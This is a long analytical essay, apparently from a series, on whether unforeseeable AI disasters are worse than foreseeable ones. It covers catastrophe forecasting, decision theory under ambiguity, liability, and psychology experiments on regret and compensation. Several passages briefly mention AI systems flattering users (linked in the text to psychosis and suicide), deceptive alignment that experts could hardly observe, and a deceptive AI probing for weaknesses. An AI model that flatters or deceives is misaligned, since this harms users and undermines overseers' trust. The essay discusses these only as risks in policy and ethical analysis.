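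None of these steps is hard to imagine, but as with the Buffalo River flood, the whole sequence is hard to predict. Suppose there are 1,000 possible sequences of this kind, at most one of which can happen, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. No single sequence would be worth its own plan, yet the chance that one of them happens is 10%. So the hot mess could be the most likely kind of AI disaster even though each detailed version of it is very unlikely.

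In Barak's story, the US ban responds to a danger everyone could foresee, terrorists using AI, and helps start the arms race. He argues more generally that measures against one bad scenario can make another more likely. For example, restricting access to powerful models might prevent some misuse but would also give more power to the few people who still had access. A government that prepared only for foreseeable dangers could therefore make the unpredictable ones worse.

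Barak is guessing which kind of disaster is most likely, though, and doesn't claim that a war reached by this route would be worse than a planned one. To guard against it, he recommends making AI systems safer and sharing the economic gains widely, which should reduce the risk of many such sequences at once. He also thinks AI will more likely than not be very good for humanity.

### When nobody survives to learn

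Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will be able to study a disaster caused by the most dangerous AI and avoid the next one, as survivors of other disasters can. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain why, using examples from spaceflight and aviation.

On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could work out that the movement of a door had probably worn away the insulation on a silver-plated copper wire near a cooling line that tended to leak. The cabin contained pure oxygen and flammable materials. The crew couldn't open the hatch without first venting the cabin, and the controls for that were behind the fire. NASA learned from the mistake, and six of the seven spacecraft it later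 sent to land on the Moon did so. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration investigates every aeroplane crash so thoroughly that it keeps fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot learn in this way. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. They note that in August 2025 models were still flattering their users too much, months after widely reported cases in which flattery had led to psychosis and suicide. They compare the developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was poisoning them.

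People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and understand the technology well enough to find the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that, besides lacking this understanding, people would not survive a failure of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In their view, a system that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. Any early disaster would come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a plague, for example, AI companies could say that this proved the need for a more powerful AI to defend against plagues.

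Yudkowsky and Soares see Covid-19 as a warning that governments failed to act on, a view Yudkowsky also held in 2021. Some experts had said that a laboratory accident might start a pandemic, and when Covid-19 came, nobody could rule out that one had. Governments still did not ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want people to prepare now, so that someone is ready to act if a warning about AI comes.

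Yudkowsky and Soares have written a book describing the disaster they fear most, so that disaster is not an unpredictable one. A failure can be final whether or not anyone foresaw it, but finality matters more when nobody did. People knew to avoid a nuclear war between superpowers without having fought one, because they could work out roughly what it would be like. If nobody can describe a danger, people get their first information about it from the first failure, and they can't use that information if the failure kills everyone.

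### Whether people prevent what they foresee

These arguments show that surprises are dangerous, but not that they are more dangerous than foreseeable disasters. Supporters of this view also need Diaz's other claim, that people can ward off what they can imagine. His main example is polio. He writes that futurists predicted in 1950 that it would be one of the great plagues of the twenty-first century. Three years later Jonas Salk had a vaccine, and the disease is now nearly gone.

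But polio was already paralysing children in 1950, and scientists had been working on it for decades, so people didn't have to imagine it. Imagining a danger also doesn't guarantee that people can do anything about it. People have always known that earthquakes happen and still can't stop them. They can put up stronger buildings, which is useful but much less than Diaz promises.

The history of the ozone layer is a better example. The chemist Rowland said in his Nobel lecture that his work began with a discovery by James Lovelock, who had found that the air contained almost as much of one chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a gas used in refrigerators and spray cans, as manufacturers had ever produced. In 1974, Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs would destroy ozone. The United States banned them from most spray cans four years later, before anyone had detected serious damage.

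Scientists foresaw that CFCs would deplete ozone, but not that the loss over Antarctica would be so severe. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1982 that the world would lose 5–9% of its ozone over 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. Three years later, British scientists reported that October ozone over Antarctica had dropped by about 30%. No study had predicted that this part of the atmosphere would be so sensitive.

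Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't* describes the discovery of the ozone hole as a "bolt from the blue" that spurred perhaps the best-coordinated international response to any environmental crisis. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs and similar chemicals, in September 1987. The protocol is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

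Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. Progress isn't steady from year to year. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, found that unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak.

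So people had foreseen the danger but responded fully only after a surprise. The surprise was useful because it was survivable and scientists already had a theory that could explain it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the scientists were close enough to understanding the problem to learn from the failure. *Warning shots*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, gives a similar account of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Most Americans already knew vaguely about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile test that August, but neither had registered deeply until Sputnik.

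Climate change is a counterexample to Diaz's claim. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C, at least temporarily, after "decades of insufficient climate action". According to the programme's summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions would have to fall 45% between 2025 and 2035 to minimise the overshoot and bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. The new pledges from about two-thirds of countries would cut emissions by 11–15% if kept in full.

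### Sleepwalk bias

A more careful version of Diaz's claim is that people respond to visible dangers more often than forecasters expect. Stefan Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters too often assume people will sleepwalk into disaster. He mentions Marx, who thought the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and the predictions of chaos from the Y2K computer bug.

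Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to change it, and forecasters tend to confuse predictions with warnings. The warning "There will be a disaster unless we act" can be true even if the disaster is unlikely, because people probably will act. A frightening prediction may prevent the event it predicts. For this reason, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later post that builds on Schubert's, recommends making more conditional predictions, such as how likely a disaster would be if nobody acted.

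Taleb suggests why we might overlook successful prevention. He imagines a legislator who makes airlines install locked cockpit doors just before the September 11 attacks, and so prevents them. Nobody would know the attacks had been prevented, so the public would remember only an expensive and annoying rule, and might vote the legislator out. If many disasters are prevented this way, people who study history will see the warnings that failed but miss many that worked.

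Some readers of Schubert's post disagreed. One pointed out that diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and that the crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Another doubted that surviving the Cold War counted as a success, since the world came very close to a nuclear launch several times and the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised almost everyone. Testing whether forecasters are too pessimistic would require a representative sample of past warnings, and nobody seems to know how to collect one.

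Schubert never claimed that people always act in time. After reading the comments, he added that sleepwalking is more likely when a disaster arrives too fast, is hard to observe, or doesn't feel urgent enough to voters. It is also more likely when each country hopes the others will do the work, or when the problem is technically harder than it first seemed. Climate change is one of his examples. Burning fossil fuels is part of almost everything people do, whereas only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes.

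In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) applied Schubert's idea to AI. He thought that many stories about AI disaster depend on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", and that events had already proved this assumption false. That year, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists warned publicly of extinction, while AI was still fairly harmless. Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would have rules that include sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about hasty and badly designed rules than about a lack of rules.

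President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This shows that political attention can fade, but it doesn't refute Barnett's forecast, which still has years to run. Later that year, Yudkowsky and Soares saw a "collective shrug" in the public response to AI's misbehaviour. They and Barnett were partly measuring different things, since he counted speeches, hearings and new rules, while they wanted to know whether anyone had stopped building more dangerous systems.

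Schubert's conditions also suggest that responses will differ between AI dangers. A terrorist attack using AI would be easy to see and hard to ignore, while deceptive alignment would be hard to observe even for experts who had described it in detail. Barak fears that AI risk may resemble climate change more than Covid-19, because it could be gradual and politically contested until it suddenly becomes acute. So foreseeing a danger improves the chance of preventing it, but the size of the improvement depends on the danger.

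### Two disasters of the same size

In this comparison, people ignored a warning about one disaster and failed to prevent it, and each disaster killed 10,000 people. If people always prevented the dangers they foresaw, there would be no foreseeable disaster to compare with the unpredictable one. Because the death tolls are equal, most of the reasons for thinking the unpredictable disaster worse don't apply.

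The lack of a defence makes a surprise likely to kill more people, but it doesn't make each death worse. A faster crash is more likely to kill, but if two crashes each kill two people, the faster one isn't a greater loss. Late discovery doesn't make each death worse either. If the delay left more survivors seriously ill, the overnight ability would be worse, but only because it had done more harm in total. The fear that a disaster may have no limit makes sense only until it is over and people know how many have died.

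Finality does not make an unpredictable disaster worse than a foreseeable one of equal size. If both kill everyone, nobody learns from either. If both kill 10,000 people, the survivors can learn from both, and they might learn more from the overnight ability, since the testers had already described the danger in the other case. Finality could make the unpredictable disaster worse if only that disaster were final, but then the two would not be equally large.

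An unexpected disaster may also leave people more frightened because it has signal value, meaning that people learn from it about dangers they didn't know they faced. That fear can do damage, but someone who counts it as harm is again saying that the two disasters were not equally harmful.

The view is therefore much stronger as a claim about which catastrophe to prioritize than about which outcome is worse. Before a disaster happens, it matters a great deal that unpredictable ones may be larger or harder to stop. But a planner would still need some reason to think that extra effort could reduce the danger.

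### The chance to prepare or refuse

Someone might reasonably think that an unpredictable disaster is worse for its victims than a foreseeable one, even if no more of them die, because it gives them no warning. People who know that a danger is coming can move away, put their affairs in order, or spend more time with their families.

But the victims of the ignored warning didn't get that chance either, because the public hadn't read the report that the managers had. The people who died were as surprised by the foreseeable catastrophe as they would have been by an unpredictable one. The only difference is that somebody could have warned them, which seems to make their treatment worse.

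Consent raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object to dangerous virus research partly because it threatens "bystanders who did not sign up to have their lives risked". People do sometimes accept unknown risks, which weakens the argument that an undescribed danger is worse because people can't agree to a risk that nobody can explain to them. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree to take it even though nobody can list all the possible side effects, but they need to know that the list is incomplete.

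*The Unknowable Catastrophe* relies on the same idea. Its roulette game is meant to let ordinary people judge a technology without understanding the details, because the author thinks experts and policymakers shouldn't handle risks to all of humanity alone. The developer in the overnight-ability case could have told the public that its tests might miss something important, and lawmakers could have decided whether that was acceptable. The managers in the ignored-warning case could have told the public much more. If dying from a risk one never accepted is worse than dying from an accepted one, the victims in both cases have that complaint, and it is at least as strong in the ignored-warning case.

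Before the outcome is known, most people would still rather face the foreseeable danger. Suppose one patient has a curable illness and another has an incurable one. The hospital forgets to give the first patient the cure, and both die. Almost anyone would have chosen the curable illness beforehand, because hospitals usually remember. But this preference doesn't make the second patient's death worse than the first's, and the first patient's family may find their loss harder to accept.

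## The view that only harm and the chance of preventing it count

A consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results, would say that the hospital's two patients suffered the same loss. She would still tell the hospital to change how it hands out the cure, because a small effort there would have saved a life. Similarly, she would say that neither AI disaster had a worse outcome, and that knowing about a danger matters only because it lets people do something about it. Foreseeing a flood, for example, helps a town much more if there is time to evacuate.

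Someone who holds this view can agree with much of what the other two sides believe about prevention and surprise. But she treats these points as facts about how much good an effort would do, and she wants to weigh them against each other.

### The value of effort

The simplest way to do that is to multiply three numbers:

$$V = p \times H \times r$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the disaster if nobody makes the effort, $H$ is the number of people it would kill, and $r$ is the share of the risk that the effort removes. $V$ is the number of deaths the effort would prevent on average. Foreseeability doesn't appear in the formula, but it usually affects $r$, because engineers can test for a danger that somebody has described.

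Suppose a regulator can spend its budget on either a described danger or undescribed ones. The described danger, such as the misuse of AI to spread a pathogen, has a 2% chance, and the budget would remove a tenth of that, or 0.2 percentage points. Undescribed dangers together have a 3% chance, and spending the budget on general measures, such as faster ways to shut systems down, would remove 3% of that, or 0.09 points. If each disaster would kill 10,000 people, the budget prevents 20 deaths on average in the first case and 9 in the second. The regulator should work on the described danger, even though the undescribed ones are more likely.

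These figures are invented, and fairly small changes reverse the ranking.

| Change to the example | Deaths prevented by work on the described danger | Deaths prevented by general measures |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 9 |
| Undescribed dangers have an 8% chance | 20 | 24 |
| An undescribed disaster would kill 30,000 | 20 | 27 |
| General measures remove 8% of the undescribed risk | 20 | 24 |
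| Earlier work has removed a tenth of the described danger, and the next budget would remove only 4% of the rest | 7 | 9 |
| General measures also remove 6% of the described danger | 20 | 21 |

People who think surprises are likelier or deadlier than planners assume are arguing about $p$ or $H$, while the official who doubted that money could do anything about a danger nobody can identify was arguing about $r$. If he is right that $r$ is zero, the effort is worthless however likely or deadly the danger is. Persuading him therefore requires evidence that some precaution works against surprises, not just evidence that they are dangerous.

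His colleague wanted to fund research into undescribed failures because further work on known dangers, which a new law already covered, had diminishing returns. The two kinds of work can overlap, as the last row of the table shows. A fast shutdown procedure may stop both a model that designs pathogens and a model that does something nobody imagined, and a regulator who counts only one of these benefits will undervalue the procedure.

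### When nobody knows the probability

The 3% is the hardest number to defend, because there are no statistics on disasters that nobody has described. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) showed that people tend to prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones.

Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first holds 50 of each color, and the second holds them in unknown proportions. When drawing a red ball wins $100, most people would rather draw from the first urn. When drawing a black ball wins the prize instead, most people still choose the first urn.

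No probability can explain both choices. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when betting on red seems to think that fewer than half its balls are red. But then they should also think that more than half are black, and prefer that urn when betting on black.

Ellsberg didn't think these people were careless. He put the choices to economists and statisticians, explained which principles of rational choice their answers broke, and let them change their minds. Paul Samuelson never broke the principles. Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Leonard Savage, who had written the principles, also broke them and stood by his choice.

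Economists now call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg suggested that people who have it don't actually expect the worst, but act as if it were somewhat likelier than their best estimate. One of his rules for scoring an option was

$$\rho \times E_{\text{best estimate}} + (1-\rho) \times E_{\text{worst case}}$$

where each $E$ is the average result under one set of probabilities, and $\rho$ is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. A bet on the known urn is worth $50 on average. For the unknown urn the best estimate is also $50, but in the worst case the urn has no balls of the winning colour and the bet is worth nothing. With a confidence of one half, the unknown urn therefore scores only $25, whichever colour wins. A few people preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

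Whether ambiguity aversion should make the regulator spend more on undescribed dangers depends on which number she is unsure of. Suppose the chance of an undescribed disaster could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, but she is certain that general measures remove 3% of that chance. In the worst case, work on the described danger leaves a total risk of 1.8% plus 10%, or 11.8%. General measures leave 2% plus 9.7%, or 11.7%, so a very cautious regulator would choose them. If she also suspects that general measures may achieve nothing, their worst case is 12%, and the same caution would lead her to work on the described danger instead.

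### Worst-case rules

A person with no confidence in the best estimate can follow the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad, without using probabilities. The rule came from the theory of two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games it makes sense to expect the worst because the opponent is trying to bring it about. This is some reason to use the rule against a deceptive AI system that searches for weaknesses, but much less reason to use it against accidents.

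Minimax can require accepting a large, certain loss to avoid a slightly larger one that is very unlikely. Suppose that delaying a medical AI system for a year will certainly lead to 100 deaths. Releasing it now will probably cause none, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a fault will kill 101 people. Minimax requires the delay, because its worst case is one death fewer. Ellsberg had argued in 1956 that the rule suits only a "reluctant duelist", who has to make a choice he never wanted and hopes only to lose as little as possible.

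Savage proposed a milder version called minimax regret. For each option, you work out how much worse it would be than the best available choice in each possible outcome, then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Delaying the medical system would lead to 100 avoidable deaths if it is safe, while releasing it would lead to only one more death than delay if it is faulty, so the rule favours release, which seems sensible. But it ignores likelihood too. If the fault could kill 300 people, the rule would favour delay even if the chance of a fault were one in a million.

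Extinction causes a further problem for minimax. The Effective Altruism Forum post that compared AI to Russian roulette concluded that humanity should refuse to play. Yet humanity could still die out in a pandemic even if it gave up AI, which might have helped to stop the pandemic. If every option could end in extinction, the worst cases are all equally bad, and minimax gives no reason to prefer one option to another.

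### Choosing from an incomplete list

Ellsberg's bettors knew that the ball would be red or black, whereas people facing an undescribed scenario don't know all the possible outcomes.

Steele and Stefánsson think people can, to some extent, prepare their beliefs for possibilities they haven't yet thought of. People can't predict what these possibilities will be, but they can predict that they will discover some, because they have learned which situations tend to bring surprises. One example is solar radiation management, cooling the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs. Even its supporters admit that today's science can't predict all the effects of using it worldwide. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can take such expected surprises into account without giving up much of standard decision theory.

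Their conservationist might start with a 90% chance that the moth will eat the cactus and a 10% chance that it won't. She could set aside 20% for "something I haven't thought of", which would leave 72% and 8% for the two original possibilities. The record of other imported pest controls could help her choose the 20% figure. She would still have to guess how bad the unknown thing would be, and whether leaving the moth in its cage would prevent it.

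Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that such guesses can guide people who want to do the most good for everyone. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he proposes a version of expected value that allows for possibilities people can't conceive of, and argues that it doesn't let them compare strategies. This value is a range, because the evidence doesn't support any single number. You evaluate two strategies under every plausible way of filling in the missing details, and you can justify ranking them only if one comes out better every time.

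In the regulator's case, general measures might prevent 60 deaths if the details go one way and cause 15 if they go another, perhaps because attackers learn to use the emergency shutdown to switch off hospitals. Work on the described danger would do better than general measures under some assumptions and worse under others. This does not make the two options equal. If they were, finding that one of them could save one more life would settle the choice, but here it would not.

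DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the case as an argument with three premises. First, an impartial altruist may prefer one act to another only if she expects that an ideal version of herself, able to weigh every consequence, would rate that act higher. Second, if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she can't expect this of either act. Third, everyone's understanding is that coarse, because the consequences extend across the whole future and perhaps beyond this universe. He concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer any act to any other.

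The philosopher William MacAskill and Nate Soares suggest a common reply, which is that people should treat the unknown consequences as cancelling out because nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good outweighs the bad is different from knowing that they are equal. Discovering a new consequence would change what people should expect of those still unknown, and they could no longer be assumed to cancel out.

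Another critic, Ngo, points out that people face unknown possibilities in ordinary life and still make sensible decisions. DiGiovanni agrees, but says they can do so because they understand how things work or have succeeded in similar cases. He thinks altruists trying to shape the distant future have neither advantage and keep discovering reasons to think an apparently good project is bad. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for replies to his argument, objects that it is unclear at what point understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess.

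A regulator who counts only deaths from AI in her own country over the next ten years has a much smaller problem than DiGiovanni's altruist. She knows something about how pathogens spread and how well safeguards work, so her estimate for the described danger may be good enough to use. For undescribed dangers, she is in nearly the same position as the altruist, because by definition she doesn't know how they would work. She may have a rough figure for one option and a very wide range for the other, and the formula doesn't specify how cautious to be about the range.

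### Whether ignorance is a reason for calm

Some people conclude that if nobody can estimate the danger from AI, nobody should worry much about it. The economist Tyler Cowen came close to this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do beyond the short term. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone.

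Cowen also thought that long arguments about the future make people too gloomy. It is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a good society would fit together, so the longer people talk, the more likely destruction seems. This is a fair warning about bias, and DiGiovanni has a similar worry that people may mostly think of the possibilities they find interesting.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He gives the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a good reason to assume that people were safe.

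Alexander considers whether Cowen's essay might contain a better argument, based on history. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander answers that about a dozen times in human evolution, a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which died out. That suggests a risk near 100%. His history is rough, since some of these species may have evolved into the next. Still, anyone who prefers one record to the other has to explain why, and Alexander finds no explanation in Cowen's essay.

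Alexander suggests that Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. By that method, anyone could make the starship seem safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want. One of Alexander's examples is that their religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. That is far more specific than "the aliens want to study us", so the two shouldn't count equally. Counting scenarios can also mislead in the other direction, because many unlikely sequences can add up to a sizeable risk, as in the "hot mess".

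Alexander also rejects the idea that a danger has zero probability until someone proves it. He recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

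But Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a flaw like the one he finds in counting scenarios. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance. Suppose, though, that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, frandic or molish. Giving each a 50% chance makes a total of 150%. You can't get a probability from the wording of a question alone. This doesn't help Cowen, because you can't get a low probability that way either.

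Cowen's essay contains a better argument that Alexander doesn't discuss. Cowen expected a reader to ask whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replied that staying on the ground was no longer possible. Americans had enjoyed decades of physical safety without radical technological change, and he thought this period was ending anyway. In his view, the choice was between an upheaval that brought the benefits of AI and one that might bring no benefits. He added that AI could help with other threats to humanity, and that waiting would let China take the lead. He wasn't against safety research, and had funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

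Cowen compares the available options, as a consequentialist should. The weakness of his argument is that people can still influence how well an unavoidable change goes, just as people who have to leave a burning house by a window can look for the lowest one. He also expects that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad", even though he thinks nobody can make such a confident forecast.

Cowen has since put more weight on what governments and rivals would do. According to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued two months later that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain danger. His March 2026 article for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, argued that America's enemies won't slow down even if America does. If that is true, a slowdown by one country has a low $r$, which would be a much better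 reason to oppose it than ignorance of $p$.

Cowen has also challenged worriers to make predictions that investors could act on, as the journalist Matthew Yglesias reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). Yglesias answers that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off. Markets are also a poor test of beliefs about extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a winning bet.

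### Blame as a deterrent

A critic of consequentialism may feel that it judges the managers who ignored their testers' warning too leniently. If their disaster was no worse than the one caused by an ability that appeared overnight, the next company has less reason to read its testers' report.

The consequentialist replies that she can blame the managers as much as anyone does. She thinks the outcomes were equally bad, but blame and punishment have effects of their own, including making other managers take more care. Suppose an early release would earn a company an extra $50 million, and its managers think there is a 10% chance that it will lead to an outbreak. If they care only about money, a fine for causing an outbreak will deter them only if it is more than $500 million. No penalty could have made the other developer guard against an ability it had never imagined, though the prospect of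 a fine might have made it release the update more slowly. So she has reason to treat the two companies differently and to care which liability rules a country adopts.

Her reply gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, because they would suffer most when they knew about one. The managers would have been safer from blame if they had never hired the testers. To prevent this, the law must also punish companies for failing to learn what they could have learned at reasonable cost, and perhaps go easier on those that test thoroughly and publish the results.

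Some people will still think the consequentialist blames the managers for the wrong reason. They think the managers deserve blame even if no other company ever hears of the case. Few people calculate incentives before they get angry. A consequentialist can accept this and even welcome it, because managers may fear sincere anger more than a penalty they can budget for.

### What people are owed

Someone who holds this view will find it harder to explain why people should have a special claim to protection from dangers that others already know about. Suppose a factory owner learns that a boiler is likely to explode and kill five workers. He could spend a million pounds repairing it, or give the money to research that would prevent eight deaths elsewhere on average. Many people think he must repair the boiler, and that he has no right to leave his workers in danger in order to save strangers.

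A consequentialist can usually agree. Owners know more about their own boilers than about research, and they are poor judges of when they may ignore a danger to someone else. Workers also need to trust that the building is safe. A rule that people must deal with the dangers they know about and control will probably save more lives than letting each owner weigh the expected deaths himself. The consequentialist would add that the eight strangers matter as much as the five workers, and that their claim seems weaker only because nobody can name them.

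That answer covers ordinary factories, but not the rare owner whose calculation is correct and whose choice would never become known. A strict consequentialist has to say that this owner should leave the boiler alone. Some people would take that as proof that the consequentialist's view leaves out something important.

The objection applies more clearly to the managers than to the regulator. The managers were about to create the danger, so they couldn't excuse the release by giving the profits to safety research. The regulator created neither danger, and she has a duty to the people threatened by each. If she spends the budget on general measures and the described disaster happens, its victims can complain that she knew about it. But if she spends the budget on preventing that disaster and an undescribed one happens, its victims can complain that she knew her list was incomplete.

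When the regulator can't use the formula to rank her options, she may have to rely on such duties. DiGiovanni thinks that people who can't compare the total consequences of their acts can still follow rules such as avoiding dishonesty, and act on virtues such as compassion. If the regulator has promised to act on the testers' report, her promise is still a reason to do so, even when she can't tell whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

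## What experiments show about expected and unexpected harm

Consequentialists say that two equally deadly disasters are equally bad, but many of their opponents rely on a strong feeling that one can be worse. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied such feelings by giving people short stories about accidents and changing one detail at a time. People can react more or less strongly to an unexpected harm than to an expected one, depending on the question they are asked. The stories usually have only one or two victims, so the results may not apply to disasters that kill 10,000 people.

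### Regret and compensation

Much of this research began with norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. They argued that people judge an event by comparing it with the alternatives that come to mind. People feel a bad outcome more strongly when they can easily imagine a more normal alternative that would have turned out better.

In one of their stories, Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a lift to a man who robs him. Of the 138 people who read this, 88% expected Jones to feel more regret. It is easy to imagine Jones driving past the hitchhiker as usual, whereas Smith would have had to break a habit to do so. In another story, two men have similar car accidents, one on his regular route home and the other on a route he takes only when he wants a change of scenery. Here 82% thought the man on the unusual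 route would be more upset.

Miller and Cathy McFarland applied the theory to compensation in the same year. In their story, a man walks in on a robbery at a shop, is shot, and loses the use of his right arm. People awarded him more money if he rarely visited the shop than if it was his usual one.

Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated all three studies with 684 Americans recruited online. The table's robbery figures are the gap between two groups' average answers, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

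| | Original study (1986) | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker: Jones will feel more regret | 88% | 92% |
| Car accident: the man on the unusual route will be more upset | 82% | 81% |
| Robbery: extra compensation at the unusual shop | 0.36 | 0.09 and 0.05 |
| Robbery: extra regret at the unusual shop | Not asked | 0.50 and 0.56 |

Kutscher and Feldman ran the robbery study twice because the first found no clear effect on compensation. They had told participants that a typical award was $500,000, which might have pulled everyone towards that figure, so they left it out the second time. The answers then varied much more, but the average award still hardly depended on the shop. Kutscher and Feldman suggest that people setting compensation try to assess the injury objectively, as a judge would, whereas people asked about regret think about the victim's feelings.

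Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, combined 48 studies of this pattern, which psychologists call the exceptionality effect. In the 35 studies where participants judged one kind of behaviour at a time, the average effect was 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical reader of the exceptional story reacts more strongly than about 73% of those who read the routine one. The effect was 0.66 for regret and similar feelings and 0.39 for compensation, though recent repeats of the robbery study have failed to find an effect on compensation.

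The other 13 studies asked people to compare an exception and a routine side by side, as in the hitchhiker story. The effect in these studies was 1.98, more than three times as large. Fillon and colleagues think these comparisons exaggerate the effect, because people seldom compare two strangers' misfortunes in real life. Asking which of two AI disasters is worse is also a side-by-side comparison, so someone who considers both may report a bigger difference than two people would if each lived through one.

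### Exceptional and unpredictable events

The exceptionality effect doesn't show that people find unpredictable harm worse. Jones broke his own habit by picking up a hitchhiker, but the risk of being robbed was foreseeable. In the replication of the car story, participants rated the two accidents as almost equally random (5.74 and 5.67 on a seven-point scale), yet most still expected the man on the unusual route to be more upset.

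Fillon and colleagues distinguish a break with one's own past behaviour from a break with what people expect, and they left out studies of the latter. They found no sign that the effect was stronger when the outcome itself was rare. But this test was weak, because most studies with rare outcomes, such as a robbery, measured judgments about compensation or punishment, while most studies with more common outcomes measured regret.

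Norm theory might even support the view that the foreseeable catastrophe is worse. If regret depends on how easily a better alternative comes to mind, people should feel more of it about the disaster that somebody foresaw. They can easily picture the managers in the ignored warning holding the model back. It is much harder to picture how the other developer could have avoided the overnight ability, since it was installing a routine update that had passed its tests.

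Ritov and Baron (1994), in *Judgements of compensation for misfortune*, came closer to testing expectation itself. In three questionnaire studies, they asked how much a third party should pay an accident victim, and varied how much people would have expected the injury. In some cases the injury happened because a safety routine failed, and in others because it worked. For example, a train passenger might break an arm because the emergency brake fails, or because it works and throws her to the floor.

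Participants awarded more for the less expected injury, even when they judged the accidents equally serious. So people can think the victim of an unexpected harm deserves more without thinking the harm is greater. This resembles a third position, that people owe more to victims who did not expect the accident. It fits neither the consequentialist's view nor the view that the unpredictable catastrophe has a worse outcome.

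Norm theory explains only part of this result. The awards changed when Ritov and Baron told participants what would have happened otherwise, for example if the routine had worked. But participants still awarded more for less expected injuries when that information was the same in every case. Ritov and Baron suspect that participants were applying simple rules of thumb without thinking about them, and may also have been trying to honour an unspoken social contract. They don't think the larger awards were the best policy, because the accident was the same and the payment deterred nobody.

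When a safety device fails, people may suspect that somebody maintained it badly, so some of the extra compensation in the safety-device example could reflect anger at a culprit rather than surprise. The robbery study avoids this problem because the robbery and the wound are the same in every version, and only the choice of shop differs. But when Kutscher and Feldman repeated that study, the effect on compensation disappeared. The evidence that people want to give victims of unexpected harm more compensation is therefore weaker than the evidence that they expect those victims to feel more regret.

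### Blame

Kutscher and Feldman also asked whether others would criticise Jones or Smith more. Although 92% of participants expected Jones to feel more regret, 91% thought Smith would get more criticism. The researchers attribute this difference to social norms, since few people regularly pick up strangers. Another possible reason is that Smith's robbery was easier to foresee, because he kept taking the same risk.

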